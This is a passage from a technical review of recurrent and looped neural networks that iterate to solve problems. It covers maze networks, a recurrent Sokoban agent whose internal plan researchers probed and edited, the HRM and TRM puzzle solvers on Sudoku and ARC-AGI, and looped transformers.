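Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested this account on Bansal and colleagues' maze network. With 3,000 iterations, the network solved every test maze without loops, up to 99 × 99. Its accuracy fell sharply on mazes with loops, and running it for longer did not help. Its output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8 percent of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, including mazes that both got wrong. These shared errors are much stronger evidence than shared successes, because every correct method gives the same answer on a maze with a single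 route.

The network doesn't always match dead-end filling, however. Every training maze started at a dead end, and when Knutson and colleagues let the start have several neighbours, accuracy fell from 100 to 72 percent even on 9 × 9 mazes. This change doesn't affect dead-end filling, so the network had learned something close to that algorithm that also depends on the start being a dead end.

They then trained new networks on mazes with loops. Even a few loops in the training data greatly raised accuracy across all the test mazes, but these networks generalized less well to larger mazes. Their errors also no longer matched any algorithm the team could identify.

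Teaching a search method directly did not help either. In *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help*, recurrent convolutional networks learned to reproduce the steps of standard maze-search methods but generalised worse than networks trained only on the answers. All the networks failed on mazes whose connections were laid out differently from those in training. Supplying the steps had worked for the recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreter, but each of its calls handled only a small part of the problem.

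The format of the task also helps these networks. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) points out that mazes suit a repeated local rule when the output is a grid the same size as the input, with one yes-or-no decision per pixel. The network can then discard dead ends until only the route remains, which would not be enough if it had to list the moves in order.

### Whether the state has to settle

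Bansal and colleagues thought their networks avoided overthinking by converging to a fixed point, a state that further iterations leave unchanged. Knutson and colleagues found that after 3,000 iterations, the maze network was instead alternating between two states in 79 of 100 mazes measuring 9 × 9 pixels and in all 100 measuring 39 × 39. Its answers were still right because both states produced the same output. But a rule that halts the network only when its state stops changing would never halt it in these cases. The network from Anil and colleagues always reached a fixed point but made more errors on large mazes.

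Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, show that more iterations cannot change the answer if the state's total remaining movement is less than its distance from the nearest state with a different answer. This condition is not necessary, as the alternating maze network shows.

They trained several kinds of recurrent network for 16 steps on easy problems, then ran them for up to 128 steps on harder problems of the same size. One task was adding 32-bit numbers with longer carries than in training, the kind of test the Neural GPU had failed. A network modelled on the Universal Transformer, whose state neither settled nor clearly drifted, got 95 percent of these sums right after 32 steps but only 5 percent after 128. Another network, whose state settled, averaged 82 percent and did not lose accuracy with more steps.

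Viakhirev and colleagues tested whether settling was responsible by adding or removing one term in the loss, which penalizes movement of the state at the last training step. With the term, their main network's accuracy on harder Sudoku puzzles rose from 19 percent at the training depth to 34 percent with more steps. Without it, the state drifted and accuracy fell to 3 percent. Adding the term to another network stopped it from losing accuracy on long carries.

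Settling was not enough to solve the puzzles, though. Without the connections along Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes, the state settled more strongly than in any other version, but the network solved none of the harder puzzles. Later puzzle-solving networks also settle on wrong answers for some Sudoku boards.

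## A recurrent Sokoban player and the plan inside it

The deep thinking networks could revise a route through a maze until their last iteration, but some moves in Sokoban cannot be undone. In this puzzle, an agent walks around a small walled board and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable if that box was needed elsewhere. A network that plays well has to allow for consequences many moves ahead. Researchers have traced one such network's planning to particular weights, whereas the claim that the Differentiable Neural Computer planned in block puzzles relied on a probe alone.

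### The Deep Repeating ConvLSTM

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose state is a grid and whose updates are convolutions. The version that later studies examined has three such layers, and each layer's output has 32 numbers for every square of the board. One of these numbers, taken across the whole board, is a channel. A layer updates its cell state $c$ and its output $h$ as follows:

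$$c = f \odot c_{\text{prev}} + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

Each layer computes $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ by convolutions over the board, the output of the layer below and its own previous output. The convolutions on the two outputs cover three by three squares, so they carry information one square per update, though every square also receives a summary of the whole board. The three layers run for three steps, called ticks, before each move, and the state carries over to the next move.

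The network learned to play by reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 10 for solving a level, 1 for each box it put on a target, −1 for each box it took off, and a small penalty for each move. It had no built-in model of the rules and no search procedure. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of new four-box levels. A large feedforward network solved 96 percent, and a network designed to simulate future moves solved 84 percent.

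Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, giving the network more time with the same board, and it solved about 5 percent more of a set of harder levels. A simpler LSTM did not improve. The network also handled levels with seven boxes, where its performance fell by only 3.5 percent. A planner would produce these results, but so might a collection of learned rules of thumb that needs a few steps to settle.

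### A map of future pushes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for the plan. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would move off the square and, if so, the direction of the next such move. Another predicted the direction of the agent's next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers in one layer's cell state at that square.

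They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 when there are no missed or false predictions and lower otherwise. For box pushes, the second layer's probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. A probe given only the same square of the board itself scored at most 0.31, and about 0.4 when also given the eight neighbouring squares. This is a better comparison than the move frequencies in the block-puzzle study, but the score of a linear probe limited to so few squares is little evidence of how well a stronger predictor could predict the pushes from the whole board.

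Probes trained to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better on the network's activations than on the raw board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map of directions rather than a list of moves.

Bush and colleagues then held the agent still for five steps and read the map after each of the 15 ticks. The map increasingly matched what the agent later did. In handmade levels, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they met.

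One set of levels tested whether this growth takes longer over longer distances. In each level, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocks the way to another box at the far end. If the network has to trace a route back from the far end to discover the problem, it should need more time for longer corridors. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

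The map also changed when the researchers changed the board. In five examples, they added a wall across a planned route, and each time the network found another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones.

### Editing the plan

To test whether the map guides the agent, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In 200 the routes were for the agent, and in the other 200 they were for a box. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the state at squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As controls, they added random vectors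 of similar size.

| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, presumably because disturbing the short route can be enough to divert the agent. The result is therefore clearest for boxes in the third layer, where random vectors almost always failed. The network never solved another 200 levels with a corridor without extra time, but adding the missing part of the plan let it solve some of them.

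In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) objected that most of these handmade levels do not require long-term planning. They trained their own DRC and edited its state at single squares in difficult standard levels. Edits to the planned direction of a box changed the push as intended 49.3 percent of the time. They mostly failed when the new push would obviously trap a box. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked.

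For the agent's own path, the two figures were 7.1 and 20.7 percent, far below those Bush and colleagues reported. Differences between the tests could explain much of the gap, since the earlier test edited many squares at every step and always left a workable second route. Together, the results suggest that the plan for the boxes mainly determines the agent's moves.

### Walking in circles to gain time

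The DRC has no halting unit and always runs three ticks per move, but it varies its computation by taking extra steps. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level. The decoded plan's F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at matched times outside them.

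Two interventions support the idea that the circles provide thinking time. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of motionless steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. Graves had no comparable test for the pauses in Wikipedia text. *Looped Actor*, a 2026 study, gives such networks repeated layers and a halting rule, a more direct approach that it tests on Sokoban and other tasks.

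### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 output channels of the 2024 network directly, without probes. They classed 59 as path channels, most of which represent a direction of movement. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will move right. Of the other 37 channels, eight select the next action, eight mainly mark targets and other objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

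The researchers tested this division by erasing what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute those channels from the board and the rest of its state. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, and erasing the 37 others cut it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

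They also changed channel values to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3 percent of the time with the box channels and 53.2 percent with the agent channels. It worked more than 98 percent of the time with the channels that select the next action, but these are so close to the output that the result is weak evidence about planning. The box channels did only slightly better than the earlier probe, which worked 82.5 percent of the time, so their main advantage is simplicity. Each channel is a single number per square, so researchers can look up the weights that connect it to other channels.

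These weights extend a route from both ends. Suppose a box is in column 2 of a row and its target is in column 7. Convolutions on the board first activate "box right" at column 2, where the box is, and at column 6, next to the target. A forward kernel copies the activation one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. In this idealised case, the two segments cover columns 2–3 and 5–6 after one update and meet in column 4 after the second. Weaker kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a route can turn but tends to continue straight where possible.

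When two routes compete for a square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both stayed active. A separate group of channels holds pushes more than about ten steps ahead, so the network can plan for one box to cross a square moving right and another to cross it later moving down, without the two plans suppressing each other.

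### One plan, blocked and rerouted

Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network formed a plan on a 20 × 20 level, four times the area of the training boards. The network extended a route forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The backward route reached a junction where it could continue up or turn left. It continued up because the kernels for straight lines are stronger, so the plan was to push the box down towards the junction. At a wall, the route turned and continued in the "box right" channel until it hit a second wall.

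Wall squares produce strong negative values in these channels. The forward kernels carried the negative value back towards the junction, along the route that the backward kernels had extended from the target. As the first choice weakened there, the alternative, a left turn, became active, and the backward route followed it and met the forward route. Backtracking needs no separate mechanism, because the forward kernels that extend routes from boxes also erase failed routes built from targets.

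To check this, the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive. Instead of backtracking, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned square had lost more than half its activation after a neighbour turned negative. Reversing the neighbour's sign prevented the loss in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9 percent in the short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also arise when one direction suppresses another, so backtracking explains only some of them.

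### Whether this counts as search

The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares the values of several plans, though the researchers had low confidence in this conclusion. The competing routes found in 2025 show that the network does choose between alternatives, but it is less clear what it compares. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the activations to a learned estimate of reward. Such an estimate should decrease as a route gets longer, since every step is penalized, but the activations do not.

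In one test, researchers started the network with two partly built routes of 7 and 13 squares, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, it chose the shorter. The network thus seems to prefer the route that reaches the target first, which is normally the shorter one because routes grow at a limited speed. The network searches in the sense that it builds, rejects and selects routes, but it doesn't calculate the outcome of each complete plan and pick the best.

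### Larger boards

The DRC's final layers accept only boards of the training size, so the 2024 study replaced them with a probe that reads the next action from the last ConvLSTM layer. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than the training boards in both dimensions. It solved only 221 of 486 levels that fitted within the training size, and the probe matched the original network's action 77.9 percent of the time. Some of the failures on large boards therefore come from harder puzzles and from the probe.

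A simpler test used zigzag corridors. The network solved them on boards up to 15 × 15 and failed on all larger ones, however long it waited. The 2025 study found the cause, which is that activations fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 extended the limit to 25 × 25. It also let the network solve the level with the blocked route at 40 × 40, where it had previously failed at 30 × 30. (The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for this, but its detailed account shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

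The repair is good evidence for the description because it follows from the proposed mechanism and required no retraining. It also shows that the trained network had learned a local rule that works on larger boards, but its weights were too weak to extend routes far. The rule is still not fully general, since routes fade again on much larger boards and stronger weights prevent backtracking.

### What remains unexplained

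Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial. It does not explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route for no good reason. A linear combination of visible objects and future moves reproduced the box channels only roughly, with a correlation of 66.4 percent. The researchers also did not turn their description into a separate program and compare its moves with the network's, a test Knutson and colleagues had run with dead-end filling. That comparison would show how much of the network's play the description accounts for.

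Four more DRCs, trained from different random starting points, had similar path channels and extension kernels, and most had the same suppression between directions. The main features therefore do not depend on one training run, but the design favours this solution because a grid-shaped state and local convolutions make a map of directions easy to store and extend.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban networks that carry their state from move to move with networks that do not, using about the same amount of computation. The best recurrent network had four layers and earned more reward than the best non-recurrent one, which had eight. This is probably because a shallow recurrent network can finish its plan over the next few moves, as the DRC does.

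*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) points out that the Sokoban studies concern networks trained specifically to plan. It examines small pretrained language models, in which methods that work on directions in the residual stream (the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to) succeeded for factual recall but failed for planning. Plans in those models may therefore be much harder to read and edit than the DRC's map of pushes.

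## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model on puzzles

Two small networks from 2025 learned to solve hard Sudokus and large mazes by repeatedly revising a complete answer. They learned from about 1,000 solved examples of each type of puzzle, whereas the Sokoban network learned by playing. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the larger network, HRM, and Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Researchers have since disagreed about whether such networks reason or guess.

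### A slow module and a fast module

HRM has 27 million weights, divided between two four-layer transformers. A low-level module updates a fast state $z_L$, and a high-level module updates a slow state $z_H$:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H + z_L)$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle in vector form. The fast module runs twice, the slow module runs once, and the network then repeats this sequence once. These six updates make up one pass. An output layer then reads an answer from the slow state. An outer loop runs up to 16 passes, each starting from the final states of the previous pass, for an effective depth of up to 384 layers.

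Wang and colleagues made one part of HRM update more slowly than the other because recurrent networks tend to settle early, after which further steps change little. Each update of the slow state changes what the fast module settles to. They took the idea from the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others. In the trained network, the slow state varied along about three times as many independent directions as the fast one, while an untrained network showed no such difference. Measurements from the mouse cortex give a similar ratio, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

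### Learning from every pass

Ordinary backpropagation through 16 passes would have to store the results of 96 updates. HRM avoids this with deep supervision, which measures the loss and adjusts the weights after every pass. The next pass treats the current states as fixed inputs, so no gradient flows back into earlier passes. The model therefore learns to improve whatever states it receives at the start of a pass.

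Even within a pass, the gradient goes through only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the state has reached a fixed point $z^* = F(z^*)$, where $F$ stands for the whole update. If $J$ is the derivative of $F$ with respect to the state, the exact slope with respect to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I-J)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = (I + J + J^2 + \dots)\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

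HRM keeps only the first term, $I$. For example, the one-number update $z \leftarrow 0.5z + \theta$ settles at $2\theta$. The exact slope with respect to $\theta$ is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, but the one-pass gradient gives 1. If the factor were 0.9, the exact slope would be 10 and the approximation would still be 1. The sign is right in both cases, but with many dimensions the approximation can also point in a different direction from the exact gradient.

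*Less is More* objects that HRM has probably not reached a fixed point when it applies the formula, because it has made only four updates by then. Even in an example that Wang and colleagues ran for much longer, the slow state was still clearly changing at every step.

HRM also learns when to stop working on a training puzzle. One output estimates whether the current answer is entirely correct, another estimates the value of continuing, and training moves to a new puzzle when the first estimate is higher. Unlike the original Adaptive Computation Time, this method does not average over steps. On Sudoku, HRM averaged fewer than two passes per puzzle during training, but in testing it makes all 16 passes.

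### One tiny network

Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that the two states need no hierarchy or biology to explain them. The slow state is the current answer, $y$, and the fast state, $z$, holds the working that led to it. TRM uses one two-layer network for both updates:

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \ \text{ six times, then } \ y \leftarrow f(y + z)$$

The network's input includes the puzzle $x$ only for the first job, which distinguishes it from the second. One pass repeats the sequence three times, and the gradient goes through all seven updates of the last repetition, so training TRM does not require assuming a fixed point. The halting output only predicts whether the answer is correct. TRM also makes its predictions with a running average of its weights, which reduces overfitting.

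To find out which changes mattered, Jolicoeur-Martineau altered them one at a time and measured accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles.

| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two updates | 82.4% |
| Four layers, fewer updates | 79.5% |
| Attention between cells | 74.7% |
| Only one state carried forward | 71.9% |
| HRM's one-pass gradient | 56.5% |

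The one-pass gradient lowered TRM's score the most, almost to HRM's 55.0 percent. The TRM version that scores best on Sudoku replaces attention with a layer that has a separate weight for every pair of positions, so it cannot accept a larger grid. Its high score therefore doesn't measure length generalisation.

### The scores and their date

Both papers also report results on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each task gives two or three examples of a hidden rule, and the solver has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. The language-model scores in this table are from 2025.

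| System | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, 27 million weights | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM, 5 to 7 million weights | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 0% | 0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| A system built on Grok-4 | no score | no score | 79.6% | 29.4% |

The small networks beat several well-known language models of 2025, but by September of that year the best system on ARC-AGI was already far ahead of them. Language models have gone through several generations since, so these gaps are out of date.

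Small networks have improved too, and are now close to solving Sudoku-Extreme, though not ARC-AGI-2. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) reached 98.4 percent on Sudoku-Extreme with 13.6 million weights, 59.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary program can solve all the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, and Wang and colleagues used one to rate their difficulty, so the Sudoku scores are useful mainly as evidence about learning.

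The maze scores were partly an artefact. A maze can have several equally short routes, but the dataset accepts only one. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, 2026) found that when TRM's code rotated or reflected a training maze, the marked route often no longer followed the dataset's rule for choosing among equally short routes. With corrected routes, TRM's best checkpoints averaged 94.5 percent.

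### What drives the ARC-AGI score

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested HRM on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which are not public. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32 percent, compared with the 41 percent claimed on the public set. This nine-point drop is at the high end of normal. The two sets are not matched for difficulty, and sampling error alone on 100 tasks is nearly five points. ARC Prize took the result as a sign that HRM had not simply overfitted the public tasks.

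The team then replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size. The score fell by only about 5 points, even though the replacement was not tuned, so the hierarchy was not the main source of the score. The outer loop mattered much more. Refining the first answer once added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

Most of this benefit came from refinement during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one. Training a network to refine its answers evidently improves its first answer, so the number of passes used in training is poor evidence of how many the trained network needs.

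Later work has mostly confirmed that the hierarchy is unnecessary, although TRM lost accuracy when it carried only one state. Glass and colleagues explain this conflict. Their simplest single-state network solved 99 percent of the training Sudokus but only 55.0 percent of the test ones. They then made each number in the state a running average of the network's outputs, with some numbers changing quickly and others slowly, and let the output layer read only the slow ones. Test accuracy rose to 91.2 percent. The slow state in HRM and TRM may likewise help by making answers harder to memorise, rather than by planning.

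### Why puzzle identifiers limit generalisation

A person solving an ARC-AGI task compares the examples, works out the rule and applies it to the test grid. HRM receives one grid at a time, so it never has the examples alongside the test grid. Each grid comes with an identifier for a particular task in a particular rotation and colouring, and each identifier has its own learned vector. Training includes the examples from every evaluation task, but not the test answers, and gradient descent stores each task's rule in the network's weights and the identifier's vector.

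HRM therefore cannot attempt a task whose identifier was not in its training data. Its weights have to change before it can use a new rule, so most of the rule-finding happens in training rather than in the recursion. In line with this, ARC Prize found that HRM still scored 31 percent on the public set when it trained only on the 400 evaluation tasks, without the 560 other tasks in the original training data. Most of the score did not depend on those other tasks.

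The HRM team told ARC Prize that earlier versions had received the examples directly, which had worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but that identifiers worked much better on the small ARC-AGI set. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison. If the team's comparison is right, the design does not require identifiers, and HRM uses them because data is scarce.

TRM also uses identifiers. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (December 2025) tested a released version that scored 40 percent. When they replaced the identifiers with random ones or with a single neutral one, it solved no tasks. A person who saw only the test grid would have no way of knowing the rule either, so this result is not strong evidence against TRM, but it does confirm that the identifier supplies the rule. To test whether the network has learned rules that it can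 apply to unfamiliar grids, one could swap the identifiers of two tasks and check whether it applies each task's rule to the other's grid.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also read TRM's answer after each recursion step. Accuracy was 38.25 percent after the first step and 40.5 percent after the fourth, and two extra steps left it unchanged. Voting over 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle contributed far more, since the same network scored 29.25 percent on a single untransformed copy. This version of TRM therefore gained little from repeated refinement at test time on ARC-AGI-1. But *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) finds that HRM and TRM refine Sudoku answers over more steps than mazes, where they make most of their progress early.

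### The case that HRM guesses

Wang and colleagues looked at HRM's intermediate answers and suggested that its Sudoku method resembles depth-first search, in which a solver tries a digit, continues until it reaches a contradiction and then backtracks. They did not claim to have identified the algorithm. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, interpreted HRM's behavior less favorably, based on three observations.

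HRM sometimes fails on a Sudoku with a single blank cell, and can change the digits it was given. On very easy puzzles, it kept the correct answer only about 75 percent of the time. This is a severe case of the overthinking found in earlier recurrent networks. Ren and Liu attribute it to the one-pass gradient and a training set of only hard puzzles, which gave HRM little training in finishing a nearly complete grid. When they added easier copies of the training puzzles, with some of the blanks filled in, these failures disappeared and accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 55.0 to 59.9 percent.

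On hard puzzles, HRM's answer seldom improves gradually. The loss drops quickly at first, then stays level for many passes, and finally either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. The average loss over many puzzles declines smoothly, which hides these jumps.

The last observation concerns where the state goes during the plateau. In some runs it circles around or settles at a false fixed point, a state that reproduces itself although its answer is wrong. Ren and Liu compared such states using a count of rule violations:

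$$E = \sum_{\text{rows, columns, boxes}}\ \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(0,\ \text{count of } d - 1)$$

A row with three 5s, for example, adds 2 to the conflict count, and a correct grid scores 0. In one puzzle that Ren and Liu mapped, the false fixed point was at a shallow local minimum of this count, so the count had to rise slightly before it could fall to 0 at the solution. A network that only reduced conflicts would stay at the false fixed point. Ren and Liu consider it premature to say that HRM actually minimises such a count.

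They concluded that HRM guesses a fixed point and keeps the first one it finds. If so, more guesses should help, so they gave the network nine copies of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, used ten checkpoints from a single training run, and took a majority vote among the attempts that halted.

| Method | Without easier training puzzles | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
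| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled copies | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

### Guessing can be part of an algorithm

Some of these results are weaker evidence than others against the idea that HRM learned an algorithm. Sudden success is weak evidence because a backtracking program also makes no visible progress until it tries the right digit, after which the remaining cells may follow at once. The program that rated the puzzles averaged 22 wrong guesses per puzzle. HRM also cannot be guessing blindly, because there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ ways to fill 50 blank cells, and a hundred attempts would be useless unless each was already close to a solution.

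The failures on easy and relabelled puzzles are more serious. A general Sudoku procedure should be able to fill in one blank cell, and it should work equally well if all the 3s and 7s are swapped. HRM trained on relabelled puzzles but still solved some versions of a puzzle and failed on others. Like the Neural GPU, it had learned something that depends on irrelevant features of the input.

The attempts were also far from independent. If HRM had an independent 55 percent chance of solving each relabelled copy, and its halting output reliably identified correct answers, it would solve more than 99.9 percent of the puzzles with nine copies. It solved 73.2 percent, which suggests that it failed on many puzzles however they were labelled.

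Ren and Liu's system closely resembles local search with restarts, a standard method in computer science. The solver begins with a complete but faulty answer, makes changes that reduce the faults, and starts again elsewhere if it gets stuck. HRM provides the improving step and a test for success, and Ren and Liu added the restarts. The combination is a search algorithm, but an incomplete one, because it doesn't record what it has ruled out and so can't prove that a puzzle has no solution. A single run of HRM has no restarts, and the long periods it spends near one wrong answer are hard to reconcile with depth-first search.

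Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, turned TRM into such a search without retraining it. They found that failed runs stay in regions of the state space with wrong answers, much as Ren and Liu described. So they ran 100 copies, adding random noise to the state at each pass, and kept the answer that the halting output rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 87.3 to 98.75 percent, within a third of a percentage point of the accuracy from always choosing the best of the 100 answers.

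On 49 pencil puzzles of five kinds, one run of 1,600 passes solved 69.4 percent, while 100 noisy runs of 16 passes each solved 89.8 percent with the same total computation. Restarts also help in local search, where a stuck solver likewise gains more from a new start than from more time. The halting output was less useful on mazes, where it often failed to pick out the correct answers the noisy runs had found.

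### What happens if the network keeps going

A wrong answer after 16 passes may also mean that the network has not finished. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of TRM for 512 passes on 1,000 especially hard Sudokus. Between passes 16 and 512, the share solved rose from 59.2 to 87.5 percent for the version with attention and from 74.4 to 91.9 percent for the version without it. Each version therefore solved more than two-thirds of the puzzles it had failed at 16 passes, without noise, relabelling or a vote. The attention version temporarily lost only 16 of the 875 solutions it found.

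Most of the unsolved runs had not reached a stable state. Their states kept changing substantially, made an unusually large jump in the pass that produced the solution, and then barely changed. Getting permanently stuck at a false fixed point therefore explains few of TRM's failures on these puzzles, even if it explains some of HRM's.

The solving times allow a rough test of the guessing account. Half of the puzzles that the attention version solved after pass 16 took more than 46 additional passes. If each additional pass were a new attempt with the same chance of success, a quarter of these puzzles should have been solved within 19 additional passes and three-quarters within 92. The actual figures were 17 and 114, which are fairly close. But at that rate almost every puzzle would have been solved by pass 512, and 125 of the 408 were not. Some puzzles are much harder for this network than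 others, although the unsolved ones had no higher difficulty ratings in the dataset. A mixture of slow and fast puzzles could produce similar times without any guessing, so the match is at most weak evidence for guessing.

### Training the state to settle

*Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, March 2026) proposed training the model so that the fixed-point assumption holds. It uses differential equations to describe the recursion as a point moving continuously through the state space. Extra terms in the loss push the point towards an equilibrium, where movement stops, and require the equilibrium to be stable, so that small disturbances die out. Another term keeps the network's internal features from collapsing into one another. The model solved 93.7 percent of Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million weights, and 85.4 percent with 260,000.

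The result shows that a very small network can be both stable and highly accurate, although a stable state can still hold a wrong answer, as in earlier networks. Krishna and colleagues found that TRM does well with a weaker form of stability. After TRM solved a puzzle, its state usually became stable along the direction in which it was moving, but a small disturbance in the most sensitive direction still grew about 27-fold in one pass. *Less is More* had reported lower accuracy when a solver forced TRM's recursion to a fixed point.

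### What the states contain

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, replaced HRM's slow state during a Sudoku with one from another puzzle, and the output shifted towards the other puzzle's digits. Holding the fast state constant had almost no effect. In mazes, by contrast, copying in another maze's fast state from the fourth pass onwards reduced the share of valid routes by about half, while copying in the slow state mattered only near the end. The fixed division into a slow planner and a fast worker therefore does not describe what HRM learned on both tasks.

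Linear probes on either state could detect whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, with about 88 percent accuracy, but erasing a probe's direction did no more harm than erasing a random one. Rodrigues and Kang call HRM's method "constraint-aware iterative refinement". The interventions support the claim that HRM refines a puzzle-specific answer, but the evidence that this refinement is constraint-aware comes mainly from the probes, which failed the causal test. HRM may still use the information about broken rules if it is spread over many directions, because erasing one would then have little effect.

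### Tests outside the training range

Sudoku has a fixed size, so it can't be used to test whether a network continues a procedure on larger problems. Shakhvalieva and colleagues added two tasks that can be extended. In one, the network receives numbers and a result, and must fill in the missing arithmetic operations. TRM solved 98.8 percent of problems with results between 0 and 101, the training range, but 36.2 percent of those with results between 102 and 201. HRM's accuracy fell from 92.0 to 13.8 percent. The accuracy of their own network, which limits how far each update can move the state, fell from 96.3 to 71.2 percent.

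The other task was Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple local rule determines the next state of every cell in a grid. The network had to give the grid after a stated number of steps, which it could have done by applying the rule once per step. TRM got 7.1 percent right even within the training range, and HRM 5.0 percent, while a transformer without recurrence got 8.2 percent. A related looped transformer with a small convolution got 55.4 percent, and scored almost the same on unfamiliar patterns and longer step counts. Repeating a network is not enough to make it learn the obvious step-by-step solution, even when the task is to repeat one rule.

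## Looped transformers on tasks whose steps are known

Looped transformers learn step-by-step methods on some tasks, although the puzzle solvers did not on the Game of Life. To find out when this happens, researchers have trained looped transformers on problems whose correct intermediate results are all known. This lets the researchers check how far the computation has progressed after each pass through the block.

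### How much depth a task needs

Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles of five objects, or decide for every graph whether a path connects two points. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a looped transformer can do both if the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the input's size.

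On graphs, each pass doubles the path length the network can check. After $\ell$ passes, it has computed whether a path of at most $2^\ell$ edges connects each pair of points. A path of up to twice as many edges exists exactly when some midpoint has a path of at most $2^\ell$ edges to both ends, so the next pass only has to look for such a midpoint. Ten passes cover paths of up to 1,024 edges. But the construction needs $n^3$ blank positions as working space for a graph with $n$ points.

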